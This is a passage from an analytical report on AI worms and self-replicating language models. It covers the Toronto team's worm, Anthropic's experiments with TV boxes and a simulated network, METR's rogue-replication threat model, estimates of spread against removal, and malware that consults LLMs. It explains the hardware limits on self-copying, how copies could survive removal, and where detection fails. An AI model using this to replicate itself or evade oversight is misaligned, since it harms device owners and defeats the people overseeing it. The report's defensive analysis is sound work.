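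O'Reilly also repeated the point that large model files are conspicuous when they move around a network. This objection is weaker here than against Palisade's agents, because only five of the 33 hosts would have received the model and the rest needed just the harness. But the worm must still move the file to gain computing power, so the objection applies to the step it most depends on.

Dan Lahav, the chief executive of Irregular, told The New York Times, in an article reprinted by The Star, that AI systems tend to be "unpredictable and clumsy" and do strange things that can trigger security defences. The runs support this, since the worm failed in about two-thirds of its attempts, often with malformed code. In TechTarget's *Researchers build autonomous AI worm that can reason and adapt*, a specialist named Horwitz says the old systems and inconsistent settings in real company networks would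 slow a worm down. Horwitz thinks attackers are more likely, in the near term, to use AI for individual parts of an attack. The argument about messy networks seems weaker to me than the others, because old systems and inconsistent settings are also where weaknesses tend to be, and this worm copes with variety comparatively well.

Other specialists were more alarmed. Gary McGraw, who heads the Berryville Institute of Machine Learning, called the result bigger than Anthropic's Mythos because a generic model that anyone can download was good enough to drive a worm. David Lie, a University of Toronto computer scientist who reviewed the paper but wasn't on the team, called it a "wake-up call" (Mogensen, 2026, *Scientists just built a powerful AI computer worm*). He also pointed out that the same technology can help defenders find and fix the weaknesses first.

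McGraw is right about the break-ins. An unmodified open model on one GPU can capture a large share of a network of weak machines, although earlier assessments had mostly assumed that such models weren't capable enough. But nobody has yet shown such a worm running on the machines it captures, so McGraw's reading goes too far if it implies that the worm is ready for use.

### Why they published, and what they kept back

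Guan and colleagues say they began the project because public debate focused on the largest models and dismissed small, free ones as too weak to matter. They wanted to find out whether that was true. They published because similar research is probably under way elsewhere, including among criminals and state hackers, and defenders can't prepare for something they don't know about. Before publishing, they informed Canadian science, security and defence authorities and asked how to disclose the work without helping attackers.

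The team withheld the code, much of the design and the name of the model. Researchers who want access for defensive work will have to pass a vetting process that the university is still setting up. The team also intends to release the test network so that others can evaluate defences on it.

These precautions are sensible for a program of this kind, but they make the results harder to judge. Other researchers can't repeat the experiment or try the same worm with a different model. Guan and colleagues credit the harness with much of the worm's success, but without the harness, nobody else can check how much came from it and how much from the model.

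Even the model's size is uncertain. The paper calls it small and says it fits on a GPU with 80 gigabytes of memory after quantization, which means storing each parameter less precisely. Such a GPU could hold a model with somewhat fewer than 80 billion parameters at one byte each, or well over 100 billion at half a byte each. The worm's model could therefore be a small one like Qwen3.6-27B, which would fit on many cheaper GPUs, or a mid-sized one that needs a data-centre GPU.

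## Could it run on cheap devices instead of servers?

Guan and colleagues ran their worm's model on GPUs with 80 gigabytes of memory. The botnets that grew to millions of machines ran on TV boxes, cameras and routers, and a cheap TV box has about 4 gigabytes. Hardware may therefore be the tightest limit on a worm that carries its own model. Even a worm that is good at breaking in can't run on a machine without enough memory for its model, and it achieves little if the model runs too slowly. In October 2026 Anthropic published experiments on whether cheap devices could be enough.

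### Memory and speed

Developers often shrink a model by storing each parameter in four bits, or half a byte. At that precision, the weights of a 26B model take up

$$26 \times 10^9 \times \tfrac{4}{8} \text{ bytes} = 13 \text{ gigabytes}$$

That is more than three times the TV box's 4 gigabytes of memory, and the operating system uses some of that. Even an 8B model would fill the memory.

In practice a model needs more memory than this sum suggests. Saxton (2026), in *A language model on the computer that runs my lights*, tested Google's Gemma 3 1B on a cheap single-board computer with 4 gigabytes of memory. At four bits per parameter its weights should take up half a gigabyte, but the file was 768 megabytes and memory use peaked at about 1.3 gigabytes. The 4B version would have needed about 3.6 gigabytes, but the board had only 3 to spare because it was also running the lights.

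Memory also limits speed. A model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and for each token the processor has to read every parameter it uses. So, for a single stream of text,

$$\text{tokens per second} \le \frac{\text{bytes the processor can read per second}}{\text{bytes it must read per token}}$$

Saxton's board wrote about 13 tokens a second, so it was reading roughly 10 gigabytes of weights a second. If the same board had room for 13 gigabytes of weights and used all of them for every token, it would write less than one token a second. Some models use only a fraction of their parameters for each token. Gemma 4 26B, which Anthropic put on TV boxes, uses about 4 billion of its 26 billion, so it can write faster than its size suggests, though all 26 billion still have to be in memory.

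The 1B model was fast enough on Saxton's board and passed six of eight checks. It followed simple rules and correctly turned "about a third" into 33, but it also tried to switch on a garage light that wasn't on its list of devices, which would be a serious mistake in an agent. This was one evening's test with six prompts, but models of 4B to 9B also did badly on the harder CyberGym tasks and in *Tiny Enough to Break In*. A single cheap device can run a small enough model quickly, but a model that small is probably too weak to break into much.

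### Anthropic's three experiments

Anthropic researchers Zhou and Freeman argue in *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter* (2026) that small models may be months away from being able to copy themselves across household devices such as smart ovens and TV boxes. Their evidence comes from three main experiments, each using different hardware and addressing a different part of the problem. *Claude团队又搞事* (2026), an article from the Chinese technology site 量子位, names the models.

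| | TV boxes | Unfamiliar hardware | Simulated network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who set up the model | The researchers | Qwen3.5-9B | GLM-5.2 |
| Model they set up | Gemma 4 26B | Llama 3.1 8B | Llama 3.1 8B |
| Hardware | 15 Android TV boxes | Nine types of hardware | Eight cloud machines imitating Android devices |
| Result | 0.39 tokens a second | Worked on eight of the nine types | Reached all eight machines in four of five trials |

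No experiment had a small model break into a cheap device, install itself there and go on to the next one.

### A 26B model on 15 TV boxes

The TV boxes cost about $55 each and had 4 gigabytes of memory. A language model consists of layers, each of which works on the output of the one before. The researchers gave each box two layers of Gemma 4 26B, so each token had to pass through all 15 boxes in turn. At four bits per parameter, each box would hold less than a gigabyte of weights.

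Together the boxes wrote 0.39 tokens a second. That is

$$0.39 \times 86{,}400 \approx 34{,}000 \text{ tokens a day}$$

or roughly 18 English words a minute, which is slower than most people type.

An agent needs many words to attack a computer. Guan and colleagues' worm sent the model hundreds of queries for each target. Suppose an attempt takes 300 queries and the model writes 500 tokens in answer to each (both invented figures). The attempt then takes 150,000 tokens, and the 15 boxes need

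$$\frac{150{,}000}{34{,}000} \approx 4.4 \text{ days}$$

to write them. A GPU that writes 50 tokens a second would need 50 minutes. With the 32% success rate of Guan and colleagues' worm, the boxes would capture a new device about every two weeks. They would need 15 new devices to run a second copy of the model, which would take nearly seven months.

Even the seven-month estimate is optimistic in one respect, because it leaves out the time the model spends reading. An agent has to read the output of every command it runs, and the model on Saxton's board read text only about three times as fast as it wrote it.

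Zhou and Freeman expect a worm built on small models to spread slowly, but to double in days rather than months. At the speed they measured, a group of 15 boxes could use about 100,000 tokens in total over three days. To double in that time, it would have to take over 15 new boxes with fewer than 7,000 tokens for each. That might be enough if every new box were as easy to enter as the last and needed the same set-up, but not if the worm had to work out a separate attack for each device, which is the main ability a model is supposed to add. A faster device or a smaller model would allow more tokens, though a smaller model would probably fail more often.

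The 15 boxes were on one local network, whereas hijacked boxes would mostly be in different homes. This would slow the model only modestly, because each token already takes about 2.6 seconds. If each transfer between boxes took an extra 0.05 seconds (an assumed delay), a token would take 3.3 seconds and the speed would fall to about 0.3 tokens a second.

Reliability could be a bigger problem, since people unplug their TV boxes and home connections fail. If each box is available 99% of the time, independently of the others, all 15 are available together

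$$0.99^{15} \approx 86\%$$

of the time. At 95% per box, this falls to 46%. 量子位 writes that a network of such boxes wouldn't notice if somebody unplugged one. That is true of a botnet with thousands of groups, but the group that lost the box would have to stop until another took over its layers.

The researchers themselves also divided the model among the boxes. The experiment is good evidence that very cheap hardware can hold a 26B model and produce output with it, but it didn't test whether a worm could find 15 boxes, split itself among them and keep them working together.

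### What two million boxes would add up to

A large botnet would have many such groups. Kimwolf's two million devices would make about 133,000 groups of 15. According to 量子位, Zhou and Freeman calculate that these groups could write 80,000 tokens a second in total, as much as 40 H100 data-centre GPUs. The total looks a little high, because at the measured speed

$$133{,}000 \times 0.39 \approx 52{,}000 \text{ tokens a second}$$

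The original comparison implies that each GPU produces 2,000 tokens a second. At that rate, 26 GPUs would match this output. Guan and colleagues used 30 GPUs for their worm, so one of the largest botnets on record would have about as much computing power for running a model as one university experiment.

Forty GPUs would fit in five servers. A worm that captured five such servers would have as much capacity as one that captured two million TV boxes, and it could run larger models much faster. The boxes would have the advantage of being spread over millions of homes, and Zhou and Freeman stress that there would be no central point to switch off.

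Cheap devices could help a worm without running a model, as the weak machines do in Guan and colleagues' design. The TV-box experiment suggests that if these devices had no captured GPU machine to rely on, the worm could continue, but very slowly.

### Setting up on unfamiliar hardware

In the second experiment, Qwen3.5-9B got another model, Llama 3.1 8B, running on eight of the nine types of hardware tested. It had to install the right software for each processor and operating system and deal with any errors. An agent that breaks into an unfamiliar device also has to get a model running there, and many of Palisade's agents failed at this step or at the copying before it.

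Not all nine were cheap household devices. According to 量子位, they included the Jetson Nano, a small Nvidia computer board, but also a Mac and a machine with an RTX 4090, an expensive gaming GPU with far more memory than a TV box. The experiment is therefore a better test of how well a small model handles different kinds of devices than of whether it could run on a smart oven.

The eight types probably include every one on which the model succeeded at least once, so eight out of nine doesn't mean that 89% of its attempts succeeded. In a related test, the same 9B model at first completed the set-up in only 45% of its attempts.

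In that related test, agents left notes on what had gone wrong, and later copies started with those notes. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic says small AI models could soon copy themselves onto everyday devices*, reports that the success rate rose from 45% in the first generation to as much as 84% in later ones. The test ran for six generations, and 量子位 gives a range of 61% to 84% for those after the first, so 84% was the best result and the usual improvement was smaller.

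Even 61% is a large improvement, given that the model's weights didn't change. It would raise $p_{\text{start}}$, and with it the success rate of the whole chain, by about a third. Outside a test, notes would help more when the devices are similar. Two TV boxes of the same make probably fail in the same way, so a note about one should help with the other.

Notes helped more than advice from a stronger model. The researchers also let the 9B model consult Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 when it got stuck, but this made no difference because the small model was often too confused to produce a useful question.

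### The simulated network

Only the third experiment included spreading from one machine to the next. The researchers built a closed network of eight cloud machines running software that imitates Android devices, and started a worm on one of them. The agent had to find the other machines, transfer the files, set up a working model on each and start the next generation of the worm. GLM-5.2 was the only open-weight model that completed every step. It reached all eight machines in four of five trials and seven in the other. With only five trials, the true rate of reaching all eight could plausibly be between about 38% and 96%.

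Smaller models could do many of the steps but made mistakes when they had to do them in sequence. Palisade's small agents had a similar weakness, although some finished the whole process on hosts with large GPUs.

GLM-5.2 is one of the leading open models, which have far more than 130B parameters. Even a 130B model would take up 65 gigabytes at four bits per parameter, the combined memory of 16 TV boxes. The Dispute Index's *Anthropic's self-replicating AI warning and its critics* (2026) reports that the simulated devices were too small to run the model that directed the copying, so it ran on a separate server.

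GLM-5.2 installed a working 8B model on each device, but that model didn't carry out the attacks. The worm depended on GLM-5.2 and its server at every generation, so switching off the server would have stopped it everywhere. GLM-5.2 installed a different model rather than a copy of itself, as Claude Opus did when it installed Qwen in Palisade's experiment.

The simulated devices probably also had more memory than the real TV boxes. Even at four bits per parameter, the weights of an 8B model take up 4 gigabytes, which would leave a real box no memory for its own software.

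Zhou and Freeman expect models of up to 30B parameters to match GLM-5.2 by the end of 2026, if small models keep improving at their past rate. Such a model would be skilled enough, but its weights would still need 15 gigabytes of memory. That is too much for one TV box, so it would have to run on a machine with more memory or on a group of TV boxes.

### The objections

Gregory Kurtzer, who founded the Rocky Linux operating system and runs the software company CIQ, thinks the experiments don't support the warning. He wrote on X that they showed no self-replication, hacking or agency, even though the experiment "was engineered to succeed." Nolan lists three of his reasons: the researchers' own test software launched the agents, the agents' instructions told them to spread, and the researchers deliberately let anyone into the target machines without a login.

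The missing login is the most important of these points because it removes almost all of the break-in step, setting $p_{\text{break in}}$ close to 1. The paper also says that this makes its result an upper bound on success in the real world. Still, an unlocked target is more realistic for TV boxes than for company servers, given how many boxes Kimwolf and BadBox 2.0 took over. A worm that relied on the easiest boxes would have to compete for them with ordinary botnets, which need almost no memory and can try a new address in a fraction of a second.

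Kurtzer's complaint about the instructions matters less. It means we can't conclude whether an AI would decide on its own to spread, but a criminal releasing a worm would write this kind of prompt.

The objection to the test software is harder to assess. A real worm has to start its own successor, and Palisade's 122B model seemed to do worse when its agents had to start their own successors. If the test software did part of this work for GLM-5.2, the result of four out of five overstates how well an unaided agent would do.

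Kurtzer is right about self-replication in the simulated network, since the model doing the work never moved. Neither the TV boxes nor the hardware test involved spreading. Saxton quotes a similar statement from Zhou and Freeman's paper: "We don't yet have a full rogue replicator."

The Dispute Index reports similar objections from the AI researcher Ravid Shwartz-Ziv and from Brandon Vigliarolo, a journalist at The Register. Ethan Mollick, a professor at the Wharton business school, was more sympathetic and called the work a reminder to watch for capability thresholds. His is probably the fairer reading of the small models' results, because these models can already do several of the steps, and testing the steps separately can show which ones still fail. But the headline claim requires both a small model with GLM-5.2's skill and cheap hardware that can run it at a useful speed, and the experiments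 showed neither.

### How many hosts could run a useful model?

If TV boxes are too slow, the number of faster computers a worm can reach limits how far it can grow. Published totals allow a rough estimate of that number for a model with about 27 billion parameters, the size of the smallest one that completed Palisade's chain.

Guan and colleagues estimate 15 to 20 million data-centre GPUs, which would fill about two million servers at eight GPUs each. If a worm could reach and break into one in 100 of those servers (an invented share), it could use about 20,000. Some of these would be AI servers that their owners had left open to the public by mistake. They would need the least preparation because they already have the software for running a model, but the shipment figures don't show how many there are.

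Personal computers are far more numerous, and some can run such a model. In *Small models, big threats*, a paper from the research organisation RAND, Puri (2026) finds that models under 30 billion parameters increasingly run on consumer hardware. Puri estimated the computing needs of disinformation campaigns, voice-cloning fraud and similar crimes, and found that nearly all could run on machines that anyone can buy. But one of the two chips in the comparison is the M2 Ultra, which Apple sold in expensive desktop computers. An ordinary office laptop has much less power and often not enough memory.

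Past worms give an idea of how many personal computers an attacker might reach. If one in 20 infected machines could hold a 27B model and run it at a reasonable speed, an outbreak as large as WannaCry would include 15,000 suitable hosts, and one as large as Conficker would include 300,000. The one-in-20 share is also an invented figure.

| Hardware | Published total | Assumption | Hosts for a model of about 27B |
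|---|---|---|---|
| Servers with GPUs | 15–20 million GPUs | Eight per server, one server in 100 open to attack | About 20,000 |
| Personal computers, as many as WannaCry infected | 300,000 | One in 20 powerful enough | 15,000 |
| Personal computers, as many as Conficker infected | 6 million | One in 20 powerful enough | 300,000 |
| TV boxes, as many as Kimwolf infected | 2 million | 15 boxes per copy | 133,000 groups, at about 0.4 tokens a second each |

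These estimates depend far more on the invented shares than on the published totals. If only one server in 1,000 were open to attack, the figure in the first row would fall to about 2,000. The estimates also cover whole populations, in which a worm would have to find the suitable hosts among many more that it couldn't use. On these assumptions, a worm that picked personal computers at random would capture 20 for every one that could run its model.

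Even so, the estimates don't suggest that a worm would immediately run out of hardware. Twenty thousand servers with eight GPUs each would have 160,000 GPUs and about 4,000 times the computing power that 量子位 reports for two million TV boxes.

More devices could also serve as hosts if smaller models became good enough. Puri compared the scores of more than 5,000 open models on a set of general tests and found that the model size needed for an average score of 35% had fallen about tenfold in a year. If the size needed for hacking fell by as much, a 2.7B-parameter model could do what a 27B model does now. Its weights would take about 1.4 gigabytes, which leaves some room on a board like Saxton's. However, Puri warns that developers may have tuned their models to do well on such tests, and a score of 35% on general questions falls far short of showing that a model can break into a computer.

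## Would it survive attempts to remove it?

Every hijacked computer has an owner who may notice a problem and restart, repair or unplug the machine. A worm that carries a model would lose copies this way from its first day. It would last only if the remaining copies replaced the lost ones fast enough.

### Copying against removal

The reproduction number $R$, the number of new copies that each copy leaves behind, also follows from how fast a copy spreads and how long it lasts. If a copy makes $b$ new copies a day and lasts $L$ days on average, then

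$$R = b \times L$$

Take a population that would double every three days if nobody removed anything. Growth at a rate of $b$ a day doubles a population in $\ln 2 / b$ days, so $b$ is about 0.23, or one new copy every 4.3 days. The population stays level when an average copy lasts just long enough to replace itself:

$$L = \frac{1}{b} = \frac{3}{\ln 2} \approx 4.3 \text{ days}$$

If copies last less than this threshold on average, the population shrinks, even though many of them still spread. The threshold is longer than three days because new copies start copying too, so an undisturbed population doubles before the average copy has copied itself once.

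Three days is a reasonable doubling time to try. Zhou and Freeman expect a worm built on small models to double in days. For the worm of Guan and colleagues, a rough estimate of 0.75 attempts per copy per day, with 32% of them succeeding, gives 2.9 days.

The same numbers show how much removal would slow an outbreak. Suppose each copy has the same chance of removal every day, so that half of the copies are gone after $h$ days. The population's actual doubling time $D$ is then

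$$\frac{1}{D} = \frac{1}{3} - \frac{1}{h}$$

If $h$ is 14 days, the population doubles every 3.8 days instead of every three, a small difference. If $h$ is two days, $D$ is minus six, so the population halves every six days. Even then, a thousand copies would take about two months to fall to one.

A few neglected machines can also keep the population growing even when defenders remove most copies quickly. Suppose defenders remove nine copies in ten after one day, but the tenth runs for 60 days on a neglected machine. The average lifetime is then 6.9 days and the population still grows, although it doubles only about once a month.

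It matters, too, whether owners fix the weakness or only remove the program. The growth equation for Slammer needs one more term to allow for removal. If $a$ is the share of vulnerable hosts that have a copy, then

$$\frac{da}{dt} = b\,a\,(1-a) - \frac{a}{L}$$

Growth stops when the share of vulnerable hosts with a copy, $a$, reaches $1 - 1/R$. With an $R$ of 3, that is two-thirds of them at any one time. The worm could stay at that level indefinitely because cleaned hosts can catch it again, as cameras did with Mirai. If every owner also fixed the weakness when removing the worm, the outbreak would end, but about 94% of the vulnerable hosts would have had a copy at some point. Patching before the outbreak does more good. If it lowered $R$ to 1.5, the worm would reach about 58% of the hosts that were still vulnerable.

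### Which numbers come from tests

On average, a copy has to last at least as long as it takes to make another one. Estimates of how long copying takes, based on earlier experiments, vary widely depending on what we assume about the targets.

| Case | Average lifetime a copy needs | Main assumption |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-27B, tested by Air and colleagues | About 3 hours | One attempt an hour, on easy targets that somebody has already found |
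| The worm of Guan and colleagues | 4.2 days | Every host has a weakness, and the researchers supply the GPUs |
| The same worm with one host in ten vulnerable | About six weeks | The one-in-ten share is invented |
| A model spread over 15 TV boxes | Nearly seven months | 150,000 tokens per attack, an invented figure |

The success rates behind the first two rows and the speed of the TV boxes come from experiments. Nobody has measured how many real hosts have both a usable weakness and suitable hardware, or how long a copy would take to find one. These unknowns account for much of the range from hours to months.

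The comparison also depends on how long a copy would last, which is a guess in every row. None of the replication experiments by Palisade, the Toronto team or Anthropic tested survival against active defenders. Such a test wouldn't be hard to design. Researchers could repeat the Toronto team's seven-day run with ordinary monitoring and a few administrators assigned to keep the network clean, then record how long each copy lasted.

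### The argument that nobody could shut it down

METR's 2024 threat model of rogue replication is the best-known argument that a dispersed population of AI agents would be hard to remove. It describes agents about as capable as human professionals that earn money, spend it on GPUs and work in many small groups in different places. METR estimated that agents with 5% of the market in one kind of email fraud would make hundreds of millions of dollars a year, and it found no decisive barrier to a large population.

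Authorities who found one group would learn little about the others, so they would need a separate investigation for each. Supporters of the argument point out that governments have rarely eliminated hacker networks or insurgent groups completely, even with great effort. They think some agents might survive a serious attempt to shut them all down, even without superhuman abilities. They don't claim that the agents could take over or do great damage.

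A small model on hijacked computers doesn't fit these assumptions well. Running a separate operation for months takes sustained planning, and small models still make mistakes on multi-step tasks that take an hour or two. When AISI ran RepliBench in 2025, even the best closed models it tested struggled to keep access to computing power. Today's small models may do better than those did, but nobody has published a test.

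The groups also have to be independent. Copies of one worm share the same weights and start from the same prompt, so they probably make many of the same mistakes, and whatever reveals one copy may help defenders find the rest. The agents in Air and colleagues' study copied themselves in different ways, but they all had to move a large file and start a model.

The biggest difference is probably that METR's agents pay for their hardware, so nobody else is waiting to use it, whereas a hijacked GPU has an owner who bought it for some other purpose. Air and colleagues put the rent of one A100 at $1 to $2 an hour, so a copy that ran on one for two weeks would use about $340 to $670 of the owner's computing time. Hijacking does spare a copy from having to earn money and find a supplier, two steps at which METR's agents might get caught.

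A population with no central point to switch off could still be removed, but defenders would have to deal with the machines one by one, as they did with the Morris worm. The outcome would depend on how quickly they found the hijacked machines.

### The argument that everybody would notice

A worm that carries its own model leaves signs that defenders could look for. Besides large transfers and busy GPUs, Air and colleagues list newly started model software and network scanning. Guan and colleagues' worm also contacted its other copies in recognisable ways and tried the same stolen passwords on one host after another. The researchers deliberately left out anything that would hide it, and warn that a hostile version might be less obvious.

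Failed attacks are another sign, and the worm made many. An average run included about 43 of them. If each had a 5% chance of setting off an alert that somebody followed up (an invented figure), the chance of at least one such alert during the week would be

$$1 - 0.95^{43} \approx 89\%$$

The weakest assumption in this estimate is that somebody follows up on an alert. Companies get many false alarms, and the model stays in place if nobody reads the alert. A single alert might also lead staff to only one host while copies on the others kept running.

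The worm's slowness helps defenders more reliably, since it took about five days to reach half of its network. Guan and colleagues expect this advantage to shrink as hardware and models become more efficient.

A company that monitors its network would probably notice a model running on one of its computers, but detection is much less likely on a machine that nobody monitors. It is unclear how many unmonitored machines have a GPU. An abandoned university server might have one, but a neglected router doesn't.

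### How quickly companies find intruders

Air and colleagues cited a median of ten days to detect an intrusion, a figure from the 2024 edition of *M-Trends*, the annual report of Mandiant, a security company owned by Google. The current edition, *M-Trends 2026* (Kutscher, 2026), reports a median of 14 days for the intrusions that Mandiant investigated in 2025, up from 11 the year before. In 48% of cases, the organisation didn't find the first evidence itself.

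Taken at face value, 14 days is far too slow. With a doubling time of three days and an equal chance of removal every day, it would give

$$R = \frac{h}{3} = \frac{14}{3} \approx 4.7$$

so each copy would leave nearly five others behind. The whole seven-day experiment of Guan and colleagues would have ended a week before the median company noticed anything.

But like the ten-day figure, this one mostly covers quiet human intruders, and only in cases serious enough to call in Mandiant. Mandiant attributes the rise to a subset of attackers who stayed hidden for a long time, often on "edge devices" such as routers and remote-access equipment, which usually lack standard monitoring. The median for espionage was 122 days, and one family of malware that runs on such devices lasted nearly 400 days. Kutscher notes that many organisations keep logs for only 90 days, so by the time they find an intruder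 like this, they can no longer see how it got in.

Edge devices rarely have enough memory for a language model, though they could serve as the weak machines in Guan and colleagues' design. A copy might last for months on a router, but it couldn't do much once the GPU machines were gone.

This gives defenders a better target than the phrase "no single point of control" suggests. An average run ended with about 20 captured hosts. If the worm had relied on stolen GPUs, the earlier estimate implies that only two or three of those hosts would have been running the model. Disconnecting them would leave the other copies of the worm with no model to query inside the network. If the company also blocked those copies' connections to the outside, they would be harmless while somebody cleaned the machines. The hosts running the model are also the easiest to find, because they have a large file, a busy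 GPU and incoming queries from many other hosts.

No such shortcut exists for a worm in which every copy carries the model, as in Palisade's experiment. But each copy would keep a GPU busy and store a large file on its machine.

### How quickly owners patch

Detecting copies shortens $L$. Patching lowers $b$, because each attempt is less likely to find a vulnerable host. Verizon's 2024 *Data Breach Investigations Report* estimated that organisations took about 55 days after a patch came out to fix half of the flaws that the US government lists as already under attack.

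The most skilled attackers strike before a patch exists. Kutscher puts the first attack at an average of seven days before the patch. The worm built by Guan and colleagues couldn't have done this, because it needed a published description of each flaw. It would start at about the same time as the defenders, and the researchers think it could use a new flaw within hours of disclosure, which is early enough to reach computers whose owners take weeks to patch.

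Even perfect patching would leave gaps. Many of the weaknesses on the test network were configuration mistakes, which no software update corrects.

Home devices are in a worse state. Many owners don't know that a router or TV box needs updates, and some devices never get any. No good count exists of how many owners ever patch, but judging by the botnets, few do. Conficker declined so slowly that an infection must have lasted roughly two years on average, and owners of the TV boxes in the XCPE botnet had no clean version to install.

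Internet providers can get infections removed when device owners don't act on their own. *Cleaning Up the Internet of Evil Things* (Çetin, Gañán and colleagues, 2019) tracked Mirai infections among customers of a medium-sized provider. When the provider quarantined a customer's connection, leaving access to little more than removal instructions, 92% of the infections were gone within 14 days. Emailing customers had no visible effect. Between 58% and 74% of infections disappeared without any message, probably in part because Mirai doesn't survive a restart. Only 5% of the customers who had got rid of Mirai caught it again in the next five months.

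Those results are encouraging, with two cautions. First, Mirai was unusually easy to remove, and a program that survived a restart would require more from the customer than unplugging a camera. Quarantining the device would still stop a copy from spreading that day, even if the customer never cleaned it, so how much it spreads depends on how soon the provider notices. Second, Conficker's record suggests that few providers may bother to quarantine infected devices.

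### What works without a control server

Seizing control servers would achieve little against copies that need no orders. If the copies also accept no outside commands, defenders could not remove them remotely by telling them to delete themselves. In January 2025 the US Justice Department announced that the FBI had used this method to remove PlugX, a spying program with a built-in self-delete command, from about 4,200 American computers.

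Most other defences don't depend on a central server. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), a paper on hidden weaknesses in AI agents, accepts that a well-distributed worm might keep running after its original attacker was gone. But the paper concludes that dividing up networks, isolating hosts, cancelling stolen passwords and patching would still cut the paths the worm spreads along.

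| Defence | What it changes | Without a control server |
|---|---|---|
| Seizing control servers | Cuts copies off from their operator | Achieves little |
| Network monitoring | Shortens the life of each copy | Works where somebody acts on the alerts |
| Dividing up the network | Reduces the hosts a copy can reach | Works |
| Cancelling stolen passwords | Closes a way into further hosts | Works, but only for break-ins that use passwords |
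| Quarantine by internet providers | Stops a device from spreading the worm | Works, mainly for homes |
| Patching and safer devices | Reduces the number of weak hosts | Works, but slowly |

Guan and colleagues recommend dividing networks into sections, which they hadn't done with their own. Most cameras and printers have no reason to contact a company's servers directly, and if the network blocks such connections, a captured camera can reach few other machines. They also recommend "zero trust", in which the network verifies the sender of every request, even one from inside. Neither idea is new or requires a defender to recognise an AI worm.

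Because $R$ is a product, the effects of modest improvements in different defenses multiply. Suppose $R$ is 3. If owners patch half of the weak hosts, $R$ falls to 1.5 and the worm still spreads. If they instead find copies twice as fast, the result is the same. If they do both, $R$ falls to 0.75 and the worm dies out.

Coordinated takedowns would still have some use. Many GPU servers belong to a few large cloud companies, which can look for unexplained activity on their machines and switch off the ones a worm has taken over. Companies studying an outbreak could also share ways to recognise a copy, as the Conficker Working Group did with web addresses. Removing the model from public download sites would hinder copies that fetch the weights from there, but most of Palisade's successful agents copied them directly from the machine they were already on.

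AI can help defenders with some of this work. Guan and colleagues suggest that companies use agents like theirs to find weaknesses in their own networks before attackers do, and that they automate the checking of patches. The need for checking is an obstacle to patching, because an update that breaks an important program can do as much harm as an attack. But patches for the flaws that Slammer and WannaCry used had existed for months, so finding flaws was not the problem. A tool that finds flaws faster also gives owners more patches to install, and a worm could read the description of each published flaw. Such tools will help most where software can install its own updates.

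Getting $R$ below 1 also doesn't remove the threat for good. Some infected machines will be switched off during the clean-up and come back online later, and anyone who kept a copy of the worm could release it again.

### What device laws require

Britain and the European Union have passed laws that should make home devices harder to take over. Both laws deal with weaknesses that an AI worm would use, though neither mentions such worms.

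The British rules, under the Product Security and Telecommunications Infrastructure Act, came into force on 29 April 2024. They ban factory passwords that are the same on every device or easy to guess. At first, Mirai got into devices only through such passwords. Manufacturers must also publish a contact for reporting security flaws and say how long a product will get security updates. The rules set no minimum period for updates, so a manufacturer can comply by announcing a very short one.

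The EU's Cyber Resilience Act requires more and covers software as well as devices. It entered into force on 10 December 2024, but its main requirements don't apply until 11 December 2027. Since 11 September 2026, manufacturers have had to report flaws in their products that attackers are actively using, with a first warning within 24 hours. Once the main requirements apply, companies will not be allowed to sell products with known exploitable flaws, and they will normally have to provide security updates for at least five years. Where it makes sense for the product, updates will also have to install automatically unless the user turns them off.

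Automatic updates are probably the most valuable of these rules, because they work even when owners have never thought about patching a device such as a television. If most devices received a fix within days, a worm that uses published reports of new flaws would have much less time to exploit them.

The benefits will arrive slowly. The main requirements don't cover products on the market before December 2027 unless their makers substantially change them, and people keep routers and TV boxes for years. Enforcement will also be difficult for cheap boxes from obscure brands. A company that builds a backdoor into its own products, as the maker of the XCPE boxes did, is unlikely to obey a rule about passwords, so regulators would have to act against the importers and shops that sell such products.

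Device laws would also do less to protect GPU servers, the machines a model needs most. A server may run fully updated software yet be open to anyone because its administrator chose a bad password or exposed the wrong service to the Internet. The server's owner would still have to find and correct such mistakes.

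## Has anything like this happened outside a test?

By early December 2026, nobody had publicly confirmed a case of an open model running on hijacked computers and copying itself from one to the next, or even the simpler case of malware that brings its own model and runs it on a victim's machine. Recorded Future's *AI Malware*, a security company's review with examples up to late 2025, found no known malware that did this. Futurism's *Be Fruitful and Multiply* quotes Jamieson O'Reilly, the critic of Palisade's experiment, saying in May 2026 that, as far as he knew, nobody had done it in the wild with local language models. Later events came closer, especially one in October, but none seems to be a confirmed case of either kind.

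People would almost certainly have noticed an outbreak the size of Conficker, so the lack of reports is good evidence that none has happened. It is weaker evidence against a few copies running on neglected servers. An investigator who found a language model on a hacked GPU server might also assume that the owner had put it there.

### Malware that consults a model

Several malicious programs send questions to a language model while they run. In November 2025, Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* reported that attackers had begun to use such programs in real operations, after previously using AI mainly to work faster. But some of the best-known examples were prototypes.

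PromptLock became known in 2025 as the first ransomware to use a language model, but it turned out to be a demonstration for an academic paper. It used gpt-oss, an open-weight model from OpenAI, to examine the victim's files and write a ransom note to suit them. *PromptLock PoC Ransomware*, by the security company Splunk, describes a test on a machine that had 16 gigabytes of memory and already had software for running models. Splunk considered this machine more powerful than a standard laptop or desktop. PROMPTFLUX, which Google labelled experimental, used Google's Gemini to rewrite its own code.

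LameHug, by contrast, seems to have been a real spying tool. Ukraine's computer emergency team discovered it in 2025 and attributed it, with moderate confidence, to the Russian state hacking group APT28. According to Splunk's *From Prompt to Payload*, it used a 32B Qwen model to write commands for collecting information about the victim's computer and copying documents. The model is small and open, but it ran on the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models, not on the victims' computers. Hugging Face could have stopped it by refusing the requests. The model's job was also easy, since a programmer could have written much the same commands in advance.

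PROMPTSPY, an Android program, used AI to help it stay on a phone. It sent a description of the screen to one of Google's lighter Gemini models, which returned instructions on where to tap to keep the app open. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) reports that Google disabled the accounts and other assets behind the program. PROMPTSPY's method of staying on the phone therefore depended on a company that could block its access.

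*The Closed Quorum* (Fetterman, 2026) describes CLOSEDQUORUM, a Windows program designed to steal passwords and cryptocurrency without a human operator once it has infected a computer. It asks up to four commercial models what to do next and takes the action with the most votes. Because those models run elsewhere, the program is only 16.4 megabytes, about 1,600 times smaller than a 27B model at one byte per parameter. Fetterman's team at the security company Cisco Talos linked the developer to criminal forums but couldn't confirm that anyone had used the program. The version the team found had dummy access keys, so they never saw the whole system work.

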